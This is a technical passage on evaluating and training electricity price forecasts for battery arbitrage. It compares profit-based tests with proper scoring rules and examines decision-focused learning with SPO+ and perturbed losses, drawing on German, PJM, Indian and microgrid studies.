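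The strategy also does not account for how prices in different hours move together. If the two prices in the first case always rose and fell by the same amount, the spread would always be 50 euros and the trade would carry no risk. But the buying order would fail on the 10% of days with the highest prices, and the selling order on the 10% with the lowest, so the operator would miss a guaranteed 50 euros on one day in five. Real prices in different hours are positively correlated, so this problem affects actual tests too.

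The proof covers paired orders. Uniejewski's original rules are harder to analyse because a failed order leads to another trade the next day. These rules probably also favour wide intervals, since the extra trade is usually at a worse price than the one the operator missed.

### Earlier comparisons of scores and profits

Even before the proof, results suggested that this kind of test was unreliable. Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, combined forecasts from several models for the German market. They weighted the models either equally or by CRPS learning, which keeps adjusting the weights to lower the CRPS. CRPS learning took about 500 times as long to compute and usually gave slightly better forecasts. With perfect foresight, the operator could have earned 13,587 euros over the 554-day test, which ran from June 2019 to the end of 2020.

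The table shows the profits, in euros, for the group of models that had the lowest CRPS of all when combined by CRPS learning.

| Prediction interval | Equal weights | CRPS learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12,210 | 11,924 |
| 60% | 12,225 | 12,138 |
| 70% | 12,115 | 11,995 |
| 80% | 11,922 | 11,931 |
| 90% | 10,409 | 10,911 |

Nitka and Weron tested six such groups. In all six, equal weights earned more than CRPS learning with a 50% interval and less with a 90% interval. The choice of interval affected profits more than the choice of weights did. Moving from a 60% to a 90% interval lowered the equal-weight profit by 15%, while the two methods' profits never differed by more than 5% in the table.

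Wide intervals reduced profits because this version of the strategy trades only if the pair would still be profitable at its limit prices. A wide interval puts the two limits close together or in the wrong order, so the battery stays idle. In the version by Hirsch and Ziel, a wide interval makes the battery trade more. The same forecast error can therefore help or hurt depending on a detail of the trading rules.

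Across all the combinations and intervals, capture ratios ranged from 48% to 90%. Buying in hour 3 and selling in hour 19 every day would have captured 59%, although Nitka and Weron chose those hours in hindsight.

Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, approached the question from the other direction. They used several loss functions to choose among nine models for the German market, and compared the profits that followed. Each day the operator traded with the model that had performed best over the previous 30 days. Four of the six measures used the pinball loss, which scores one quantile at a time. For a quantile forecast Q at level q and an actual price P, the loss is

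q × (P − Q) if P is at or above Q, and (1 − q) × (Q − P) if P is below Q

Twice the average pinball loss over many evenly spaced quantiles approximates the CRPS. One measure averaged the pinball loss over all hours and quantiles, and three used only the quantiles that set the operator's limits for buying, selling or both. The remaining two measured coverage, one as the share of hourly prices inside the prediction interval and the other as the share of days on which both of the operator's orders would have gone through.

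Choosing models by that last measure, the share of successful orders, led to the highest profit per MWh at almost every interval width. But widening a model's intervals can always improve this share. If a higher share counts as better, the measure is not proper, and it favours the same exaggerated widths that the trading strategy can reward. The result is useful to someone who trades by these exact rules, but it is weak evidence that the chosen models described prices better.

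Among the pinball measures, the average over all hours and quantiles did best, even though the trades did not use most of those quantiles. This may again be because a measure based on every hour depends less on luck.

### What a better-designed test can and can't detect

An operator can avoid the problems with quantile limits by planning with complete price scenarios. Hirsch and Ziel draw 2,500 scenarios from each forecast, and each scenario is a possible day with 24 prices. The program can calculate the profit of every permitted schedule in each scenario, and then the schedule's average profit or CVaR. It picks the best schedule by that measure and places orders without price limits.

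If the operator maximises average profit, an honest forecast gives the highest expected profit because it leads to the schedule that is best on average. Exaggerating the uncertainty no longer helps. But many false forecasts lead to the same schedule and therefore the same profit, so profit is not a strictly proper score. Hirsch and Ziel prove this for the risk-averse case as well.

A forecast that passes the test for one battery can therefore be useless for another. For example, two lossless batteries might each hold 1 MWh, start an eight-hour day empty and be allowed one cycle.

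| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Hour 7 | Hour 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True expected price | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Forecast | 20 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 90 |

A one-hour battery buys in hour 1 and sells in hour 8 with either set of prices, and earns 70 euros on average, so the forecast looks perfect in a test with this battery. A four-hour battery can trade only 0.25 MWh an hour, so it should charge in the first four hours and discharge in the last four, for an expected profit of 55 euros. An operator who follows the forecast instead buys in hours 1 and 7 and sells in hours 2 and 8, and earns 2.50 euros.

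Errors about uncertainty can also go unnoticed. If the prices in two hours each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.9, the spread between them has a standard deviation of about 4.5. A forecast with no correlation and standard deviations of about 3.2 gives the spread the same standard deviation. The CVaR of a one-hour battery that trades in those two hours is also the same, although the forecast understates each price's standard deviation by two-thirds. Someone who used the forecast to sell a wind farm's output in only one of those hours would badly underestimate the risk.

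Real models are unlikely to be wrong in such convenient ways. More often, two models of different quality lead to nearly the same schedules, so a profit test can't separate them.

### The model that misjudged its own risk

Hirsch and Ziel tested seven models on German day-ahead prices from 27 December 2018 to the end of 2023. Two are very simple. The climatology model draws random days from the past, and the naive model takes the prices from a week earlier and adds past forecast errors. Two others use LEAR, the many-input regression described earlier. LEAR-N adds normally distributed errors, and LEAR-BS adds errors sampled from past days.

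The last three models share a regression, DLENAR, that forecasts both the expected level of each price and its uncertainty. They differ only in how they link the hours. DLENAR-IND treats them as independent, DLENAR-DEP uses one set of correlations, and DLENAR-DWD uses a separate set for each weekday.

The simulated battery held 10 MWh and was 95% efficient in each direction. It had a duration of one, two or four hours and cycled once or twice a day. The operator maximised either average profit across all scenarios or CVaR, the average profit in the worst 50%, 25% or 10% of them.

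In the table, lower scores are better. The last column shows how often the day's result was worse than the value-at-risk, which according to the model should have happened on 10% of days. It is for a four-hour battery with one cycle a day, whose operator maximised the average of the worst 10% of scenarios.

| Model | MAE | CRPS | Energy score | Days worse than the value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
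| Climatology | 69.8 | 56.3 | 291.1 | 7% |
| Naive | 34.5 | 29.2 | 160.6 | 41% |
| LEAR-BS | 16.2 | 13.5 | 79.2 | 32% |
| LEAR-N | 16.3 | 13.2 | 77.3 | 22% |
| DLENAR-IND | 14.7 | 10.8 | 65.0 | 25% |
| DLENAR-DEP | 14.7 | 10.8 | 62.7 | 17% |
| DLENAR-DWD | 14.7 | 10.8 | 62.7 | 17% |

The DLENAR models earned the most when the operator maximised average profit, as expected from their scores, but LEAR-BS earned the most when the operator focused on the worst 25% or 10% of scenarios. With the 10% setting, however, bad days occurred about three times as often as LEAR-BS had forecast.

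These two results are probably connected. When a model's forecasts understate risk, a cautious operator trades almost as if risk didn't matter, and over five years of mostly profitable spreads that earns more. An operator who compared only total profits would choose LEAR-BS for cautious trading and then take much more risk than intended.

Even the best-scoring models underestimated the risk of the chosen schedules. The optimizer's curse may be partly responsible, because a program that searches for the safest schedule tends to pick one whose risk the forecast understates. The climatology model overestimated risk. Its forecasts were so vague that the operator traded very cautiously, which gave low profits but a high Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by its standard deviation). A high Sharpe ratio therefore doesn't prove that a forecast is good.

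The choice of score matters when comparing the three DLENAR models. Ignoring the links between hours left the MAE and CRPS unchanged and raised the energy score by less than 4%, but it increased the share of unexpectedly bad days from 17% to 25%. The variogram score, which is based on price differences between pairs of hours, rose by 26%. It is more sensitive than the energy score to the price differences that a battery trades on, but it can't replace the energy score because it is only proper, not strictly proper.

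The trading rules also affected these results. A cautious operator limited to one purchase and one sale a day left the battery idle more often. Allowing up to 24 orders let the operator spread the risk over several hours, which raised profits most for the climatology model and DLENAR-IND. The test with one purchase and one sale had made these two models look worse than they were and had overstated the benefit of modelling how prices in different hours move together. When the goal was average profit, a one-hour battery earned the same under both sets of rules.

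Hirsch and Ziel also ran the quantile strategy on the same forecasts. The DLENAR models again earned the highest total profits, so the strategy does not always favour a bad forecast. But the naive model earned nearly as much as LEAR-BS, although the naive model's CRPS was more than twice as high.

### Using profit alongside other tests

Profit tests are still useful for an operator who has one battery and a fixed trading strategy and cares only about average profit. This operator loses nothing if the forecast is wrong about hours in which the battery never trades. A simulation with the right duration, losses and costs measures the operator's average profit, while the CRPS gives errors that don't affect profit the same weight as errors that do. Hirsch and Ziel accept that such an operator could do without statistical scores, as long as the battery and the market stay the same.

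Choosing a proper score also means choosing which errors matter most. Proper scores guarantee only that the true distribution has the best expected score, and no real model forecasts that distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, however much data there is.

Profit is a poorer guide if the operator may add a longer-duration battery, change the trading rules or sell in another market. It is also a poor guide to risk, as LEAR-BS shows, and to how well a forecaster identifies days when the battery should stay idle, because those days add zero to the total.

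Hirsch and Ziel therefore recommend combining proper scores for the forecast, diagnostics for the decision, and profit. The simplest diagnostic is to count how often results fall below the value-at-risk. In a more demanding one, they take the schedule one model chose and have all the models forecast its profit and risk. If the others forecast these better than the model that chose the schedule, the operator has reason to distrust the decision.

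In the German test, the DLENAR models gave the best risk forecasts for every model's schedules, including those based on LEAR-BS. For very cautious operators, even the climatology model did surprisingly well at forecasting the risk of the LEAR models' schedules. An operator with all three kinds of evidence would have seen that LEAR-BS made the most money, that its scores were only average, and that other models were better at predicting the risk of its trades.

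## Training a forecast on the decision

The measures discussed so far help an operator choose between finished forecasts. Decision-focused learning trains the forecasting model itself to reduce regret instead of prediction error.

Training on the decision could not improve a model that reproduced the expected price in every period, because that model would already have the lowest possible expected regret. Real models are too simple to do this, so they must be wrong somewhere. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) illustrates how training on the decision can then help, using a traveller who must pick the cheaper of two routes. Each route's cost is a curved function of the same known quantity, but the model can fit only straight lines. Lines fitted by least squares stay close to the 20 data points but cross in the wrong place, so the traveller sometimes takes the wrong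 route. Lines fitted to the decision miss the points by a wide margin but cross in the right place, so the traveller always takes the cheaper route in the data. The advantage of training on the decision generally grew as the model became less suited to the data.

### Why regret is hard to train on

Most training is done in small steps. At each step, a program calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each forecast price changes, and uses it to adjust the model in the direction that lowers the loss.

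Regret gives such a program almost no usable gradient. In the earlier four-hour example, Forecast B put hour 3 at 76 euros and hour 4 at 74. Regret is 40 euros for any hour 4 forecast below 76 and 10 euros for any forecast above it. The gradient at 74 is zero, even though raising the forecast by slightly more than 2 euros would reduce regret by 30 euros. Squared error always has a usable gradient, but it counts a 16-euro error the same whether or not the battery might trade in that hour.

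Another problem is that a forecast with the same price in every hour makes all schedules look equally good for a lossless battery with no trading costs. If the solver happened to return the schedule that is best at the actual prices, this worthless forecast would look perfect. Elmachtoub and Grigas avoid this by assuming that the operator follows the worst of the tied schedules.

The usual solution is to train on a surrogate loss, which falls as regret falls but has non-zero gradients. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed, as one of the first and most widely used surrogates.

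### The SPO+ loss, step by step

Mukherjee and Panda give a version of SPO+ for battery profit. As before, f is the forecast, p the actual prices, ẑ the best schedule at the forecast prices and z* the perfect-foresight schedule. J is the profit of a schedule and Π* the highest profit attainable at given prices. The starting point is

regret = Π*(p) − J(p, ẑ)

At the forecast prices, ẑ earns at least as much as z*. Adding twice the difference can therefore only increase the right-hand side:

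regret ≤ Π*(p) + 2J(f, ẑ) − J(p, ẑ) − 2J(f, z*)

Profit is linear in prices, so the two middle terms combine into J(2f − p, ẑ), the profit of ẑ at the prices 2f − p. That profit can't exceed the best profit at those prices, Π*(2f − p). Replacing one with the other gives the loss:

SPO+ = Π*(2f − p) − 2J(f, z*) + Π*(p)

The schedule ẑ, which caused the sudden jumps, no longer appears. The loss is never below regret, is zero for a perfect forecast, and is convex in the forecast prices, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

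The comparison prices 2f − p are twice as far from the actual prices as the forecast is. If z̃ is the best schedule at the comparison prices, the gradient for period t is

2Δ(q̃ₜ − q*ₜ)

where q̃ₜ and q*ₜ are the net power deliveries under z̃ and z*. Training lowers the forecast in periods where z̃ sells more than the perfect-foresight schedule and raises it where z̃ buys more. For Forecast B, the numbers are as follows.

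| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 40 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Forecast B | 38 | 42 | 76 | 74 |
| Comparison price | 36 | 54 | 92 | 58 |
| Gradient | −2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |

At the comparison prices, the battery would buy in hour 1 and sell in hour 3 for a profit of 56. The perfect-foresight schedule earns 32 at the forecast prices and 60 at the actual prices, so the loss is 56 − 2 × 32 + 60 = 52, while the regret is 40. Training raises the forecast in hours 1 and 4 and lowers it in hours 2 and 3. Once the forecast has moved by 3 euros in each hour, it is 41, 39, 73 and 77, and the operator trades in the right hours.

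Regret is now zero, but the loss is still 28, so training continues. It stops when the forecast gaps between hours 1 and 2 and between hours 3 and 4 are each at least half the actual gaps. This leaves a margin against small errors on new days. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that for a yes-or-no decision, SPO+ is identical to the hinge loss, a standard classification loss that also penalizes correct answers that lack a margin.

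They also prove that the forecast with the lowest expected SPO+ loss has the lowest expected regret if the distribution of prices is continuous and symmetric about its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extends this result by bounding how much regret can remain when the SPO+ loss is close to its minimum. Electricity prices in markets like Australia's occasionally spike, which makes their distribution far from symmetric, so the original proof does not cover them.

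The perturbed loss smooths out the jumps by adding random noise to the forecast many times, finding the best schedule each time and averaging the results. If the noise in each hour has a standard deviation of 10 euros, hour 4 of Forecast B ranks above hour 3 in about 44% of draws. Raising the forecast for hour 4 by 1 euro increases the share to 47%, so even small changes now have an effect. The gradient for a period is Δ times the difference between the average net delivery and the perfect-foresight delivery. However, each training step requires solving several dispatch problems per day of data instead of one.

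### Results in favour

Sang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Electricity Price Prediction for Energy Storage System Arbitrage*, trained a neural network on a weighted sum of surrogate regret and squared error. They used six years of hourly PJM prices and compared the network with a random forest, a second type of neural network and a copy of the first network trained only on squared error. Regret and profit are in dollars a day.

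| Model | Average percentage error | Regret | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on regret and error | 7.8% | 0.95 | 29.86 |
| Same network trained on error only | 7.8% | 10.47 | 20.33 |
| Second neural network | 4.1% | 1.60 | 28.14 |
| Random forest | 4.2% | 1.43 | 28.94 |

Sang and colleagues' main result is a 91% reduction in regret compared with the same network trained only on squared error. But that baseline network seems to have been poorly trained. Its RMSE was 0.320, compared with 0.144 when the loss combined a very large weight on squared error with a little surrogate regret. Training on squared error alone should have produced the lowest RMSE.

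The random forest is a better benchmark. The network's regret was a third lower than the random forest's, even though the network's percentage errors were about twice as large. The gain in money is less certain. Regret and profit should add up to the same perfect-foresight profit in every row, but the sums range from 29.74 to 30.81. As a result, the network's advantage over the random forest is 48 cents a day measured by regret and 92 cents measured by profit, or roughly 2% to 3%. Sang and colleagues also picked the test days at random from the six years, so all the models had trained on later days as well as earlier ones.

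The study gives a plausible reason for the improvement. The network trained on error made its largest errors in a few afternoon hours, which distorted the shape of the day's price forecast. Adding surrogate regret spread the errors more evenly across the hours, so they mostly shifted the whole forecast up or down.

Training on a mixture of surrogate regret and squared error was usually better than training on either alone. A simple linear model had a regret of 16.21 when trained on surrogate regret, 18.78 when trained on squared error and 2.15 when trained on the best mixture. For the neural network, surrogate regret alone was almost as good as the best mixture.

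Later work has extended the method. Yi, Alghumayjan and Xu (2024), in *Perturbed Decision-Focused Learning for Modeling Strategic Energy Storage*, use the perturbed approach and keep the battery's physical limits inside the training. They argue that this is more efficient than reinforcement learning, in which a program finds good trades by trial and error. *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (2025) trains the forecast through bid design and market clearing, for operators who submit price limits instead of a fixed schedule. Smets and colleagues (2025, 2026) adjusted the loss function to reflect the value of a forecast and used machine-learning models as fast substitutes for the dispatch program during training. Alkhulaifi and colleagues (2026) combined decision-focused learning with an automatic search for useful inputs, and Mukherjee and Panda describe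 their results as strong.

### A microgrid with an expensive mistake to avoid

The largest recent gains come from a battery that does more than arbitrage. *Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small grid at the Politecnico di Milano with solar panels, a battery and electric vehicle charging. The operator knows the prices but has to forecast solar output and demand. It fixes the battery's schedule a day ahead and covers any shortfall from the main grid. If the grid connection is too small to cover the whole shortfall, the unserved demand incurs a penalty of 4 euros per kWh, about 17 times the average purchase price.

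Here the forecast changes the constraints of the dispatch problem, so a small change in forecast demand can change the schedule slightly. Saleptsis and colleagues could therefore calculate gradients from the optimality conditions, without a surrogate. They trained the networks first on squared error, for a reasonable starting point, and then on the actual operating cost. The table compares these networks with networks of the same type trained only on squared error, over 64 test days.

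| Grid connection | Result | Trained on error | Trained on cost | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kW | Cost (euros) | 1,886.66 | 1,815.26 | 1,754.52 |
| 40 kW | Unserved demand (kWh) | 20.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 kW | Cost (euros) | 2,859.49 | 1,984.47 | 1,771.68 |
| 18 kW | Unserved demand (kWh) | 279.4 | 33.5 | 0 |

Training the forecasts on cost lowered costs by 3.8% with the larger connection and 30.6% with the smaller one, even though it made the forecasts less accurate. With the larger connection, the mean absolute error of the demand forecast rose from 1.95 to 2.41 kW.

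Avoided penalties account for the entire saving. With the smaller connection, unserved demand fell by about 246 kWh, which avoided 983 euros in penalties, but total cost fell by only 875 euros because other costs rose by about 108 euros. Training on cost led the networks to overestimate demand at critical times. As a result, with the larger connection, the operator paid more on most days but saved a lot on a few.

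An upward bias in a demand forecast is valuable when a shortage costs far more than a surplus. The same bias in a price forecast has little value for a battery that only does arbitrage, because it raises the expected buying and selling prices alike. The study did not test whether adding a fixed margin to an ordinary demand forecast would have produced much of the saving.

### A comparison with strong statistical forecasts

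Zheng, Favaro and colleagues write in *Accelerating Underground Pumped Hydro Energy Storage Scheduling with Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) that benchmarks consistently show decision-focused learning greatly reducing cost and regret. The benchmark by Mukherjee and Panda is an exception. It compares five decision-focused variants with several good statistical forecasts, using quarter-hourly day-ahead prices from the Indian Energy Exchange.

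The statistical forecasts are a linear regression, gradient boosting (a method that combines many small decision trees), a LASSO model similar to LEAR, and the plain average of these three. The five decision-trained variants all minimise a mix of decision loss and squared error. Three use SPO+ to retrain the linear regression, one uses SPO+ to train a neural network, and one uses the perturbed loss. Some of the five take their average price for the day from the ordinary regression.

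The battery can deliver 1 MW for four hours and has a round-trip efficiency of 85%. Mukherjee and Panda used the first year of data to choose the variants' settings, then tested all the forecasts on the next 1,158 days, up to the end of August 2026. They later added 53 days from September and October. The table gives regret in lakh rupees per MW-year.

| Forecast | Tuning year | 1,158 test days | 53 later days |
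|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three statistical forecasts | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.90 |
| LASSO | 5.24 | 2.71 | 2.90 |
| Neural network with SPO+, level from regression | 6.61 | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Gradient boosting | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.70 |
| SPO+ | 6.55 | 3.09 | 3.13 |
| SPO+, level from regression | 4.86 | 3.10 | 3.12 |
| SPO+, trained on capped forecasts | 6.95 | 3.14 | 3.46 |
| Linear regression | 4.45 | 3.17 | 2.67 |
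| Perturbed loss, level from regression | 5.56 | 3.50 | 4.65 |
| Persistence | 5.43 | 4.14 | 3.53 |

On the 1,158 test days, the plain average beat every decision-focused variant. Its lead over the best one was 0.47 lakh rupees (47,000 rupees) a year per megawatt, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.59 lakh. That lead is 0.7% of the perfect-foresight profit of 66.7 lakh.

The three SPO+ regressions give the clearest comparison of training methods because they use the same inputs as the ordinary regression. Their regret was 0.03 to 0.08 lakh lower, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The neural network's regret was 0.28 lakh, or 9%, lower than the ordinary regression's. Part of this reduction may come from the network and its additional inputs rather than the training method, since the comparison does not include the same network trained only on squared error.

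Persistence is a crude forecast, but on the test days it earned only 6% less profit than perfect foresight, so any better method had little left to gain. In the tuning year, it beat four of the five decision-focused variants, even though Mukherjee and Panda had chosen the variants' settings to do well in that year.

Careless tuning does not seem to explain the variants' lower ranking. Increasing the training steps at each update from 150 to 2,000 barely changed the three SPO+ regressions' regret on the test days, and the neural network and the perturbed variant did worse. Choosing the settings in hindsight brought the best variant only to 2.89 lakh. The average also beat the neural network for all eight battery designs tested, which ranged in duration from two to eight hours, in efficiency from 80% to 95% and in wear cost from zero to double. The smallest gap was 0.21 lakh, with double wear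 costs, and the largest was 0.60 lakh, for a battery that started and ended the day half full.

The results from the 53 later days were mostly inconclusive. The ordinary regression had the lowest regret and significantly beat four of the five variants, but its lead over the plain average was not significant. The period was also unusual, with prices at the legal maximum in 62% of quarter-hours, compared with 17% on the main test days.

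Decision-focused learning did better in a second test, on German day-ahead prices from 2016 and 2017. Price spreads were small, and the battery could have earned only about 25 euros a day with perfect foresight. Persistence lost 85% of this, the regression 33%, the neural network with SPO+ 26% and the plain average 24%. All three decision-focused variants had significantly less regret than the regression, by 11% to 20%. The difference between the neural network and the plain average could be due to chance. Decision-focused learning may have helped more in Germany because the regression had more regret to remove, but two markets are too few to be sure.

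Mukherjee and Panda limit their conclusion to the variants they built. They did not replicate the systems of Smets, Yi or Alkhulaifi and their colleagues, and larger networks might do better. They had found the plain average and the LASSO model in earlier work on the same Indian data, so the main test evaluates the decision-focused variants more fairly than it evaluates the choice of benchmark. Still, most of the evidence for decision-focused training comes from comparing a model trained that way with the same model trained to minimize forecast error, whereas an operator could also use a different kind of forecast or combine several.

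### Why averaging helps the decision

The plain average had lower regret than each of the three forecasts it combines in all eight battery designs. Averaging can produce a good schedule even when every forecast being averaged produces a bad one. Suppose the actual prices in three evening hours are 80, 90 and 80 euros. One model forecasts 95, 90 and 60, so its user sells in the first hour. Another forecasts 60, 90 and 95, so its user sells in the third. Both users receive 80 euros. The average forecast is 77.5, 90 and 77.5, so an operator who follows it sells in the second hour and receives 90 euros.

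Profit is linear in prices, so a schedule that earns the most under every forecast also earns the most under their average. Averaging can therefore change the schedule only on days when the forecasts lead to different schedules. In the Indian data, the average beat the typical forecast in it by 0.23 lakh per MW-year on the third of days with the least disagreement and by 1.18 lakh on the third with the most.

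Choosing the average's weights by past profit or past squared error did not beat equal weights. Adding the decision-focused neural network to the average lowered regret by 0.04 lakh, which was not significant.

### Price caps can turn a harmless error into a costly one

Indian day-ahead prices have had a legal maximum of 10,000 rupees per MWh since April 2023, so any forecast above that is wrong. Lowering such forecasts to the cap before planning the schedule reduces the error, but it can also remove a profitable spread from the forecast.

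In the earlier example with actual prices of 5 and 10, clipping a forecast of 7 and 14 to a cap of 10 lowered the mean squared error from 10 to 2 but also lowered the profit from 1 to 0. Clipping raised the SPO+ loss from 0 to 3. Training on this loss would have left the original forecast unchanged because its loss was already zero.

Decision-focused forecasts are especially exposed to this problem because a level error barely affects the decision, and so barely affects the loss. Adding up the SPO+ gradient over the day and applying the battery's energy balance gives

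sum of gradients = −2(1 − η)(T̃ − T*)

where T̃ and T* are the amounts of energy that z̃ and z* charge. With the regression forecast, these averaged 5.25 and 5.04 MWh a day in the Indian data, so the sum is about −0.06. The negative sign means that training pushes the whole forecast upwards. The push is very weak, since the gradient for a single quarter-hour can be as large as 1, and the push back from a level that is too high is just as weak.

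The squared-error term should in theory have kept the level of the plain SPO+ forecast within about 34 rupees per MWh of the accurate one. But with 150 training steps at each update, the forecast was on average 2,449 rupees too high in the tuning year. With 5,000 steps this fell to 427 rupees, so most of the error came from unfinished training.

Mukherjee and Panda separated the effect of clipping from that of the forecast's high average level by using the same SPO+ forecasts in different ways. Regret in the tuning year was 6.52 lakh per MW-year with clipping and 5.64 without it. Replacing the forecast's daily average with the regression's reduced regret to 4.93, with or without clipping. The high level increased regret even without clipping because it acts like an extra fee on purchases. At 85% efficiency, a level error of 2,449 rupees is equivalent to a fee of about 370 rupees per MWh bought,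 a third of the battery's wear cost.

Clipping cost almost nothing on days when it affected less than a quarter of the forecast prices, but 4.4% of perfect-foresight profit on days when it affected between a quarter and half of them. A four-hour battery discharges in roughly a fifth of the day's quarter-hours. If the forecast is at the cap in more periods than that, the operator can't tell which of them are the most valuable.

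Training on the clipped forecast does not solve the problem. When a predicted price is above the cap, changing it slightly does not change the clipped forecast, so the gradient is zero. The variant trained this way had an even larger level error than plain SPO+.

The remedy that worked is to take the level from a separate model, which Mukherjee and Panda call anchoring:

anchored forecast = decision-focused forecast − its daily average + daily average from the other model

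Decision-focused training then affects only the shape of the day. In the tuning year, the SPO+ regression had a regret of 4.86 lakh with anchoring and 6.55 lakh without it. On the main test days the two versions were equal, because the level error had mostly disappeared with more training data. Anchoring does not help every forecast. On the 53 later days, giving the LASSO forecast the regression's level on days when clipping might have changed the schedule raised its regret by 0.67 lakh.

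An operator can also leave the forecast unclipped, because a price cap limits actual prices, not the forecasts used in a dispatch program. Operators don't have to decide whether to clip in markets where prices stay far from their limits. German prices in the second test ranged from −222 to 210 euros, while the limits were −500 and 3,000.

### Who could use a decision-focused forecast

Operators who buy their forecasts usually can't retrain the model behind them, but they can stretch or shift the finished forecast, which is equivalent to changing the trading costs in the dispatch program. Mukherjee and Panda tested such adjustments in India, and even the best adjustment chosen in hindsight lowered regret by at most 0.07 lakh per MW-year. Averaging several purchased forecasts also needs no access to the models and was worth more in the same data, though each extra subscription costs money.

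A forecast trained for one battery may also serve other users badly. A forecast provider's customers own batteries with different durations, efficiencies and wear costs, and some own wind farms or power plants, for which the price level matters a great deal. In the PJM study, the neural network trained only on surrogate regret had an RMSE four times that of the version with the largest weight on squared error. Keeping squared error in the loss makes the forecast useful to more customers but loses some of the reduction in regret. The alternative is to train a separate model for each battery, as Mukherjee and Panda did for their eight designs, and to retrain it when the battery's costs or trading rules change.

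Computing time is a smaller obstacle for a simple battery. Training the SPO+ regression for the Indian tuning year with 150 steps per update required solving about 35,000 dispatch problems and took 32 seconds on one processor core. With 5,000 steps, it required solving about a million problems and took less than seven minutes. Training takes longer with the perturbed loss, or if the dispatch problem includes on-off decisions or several markets. Smets and colleagues developed fast substitutes for the dispatch program for such cases.
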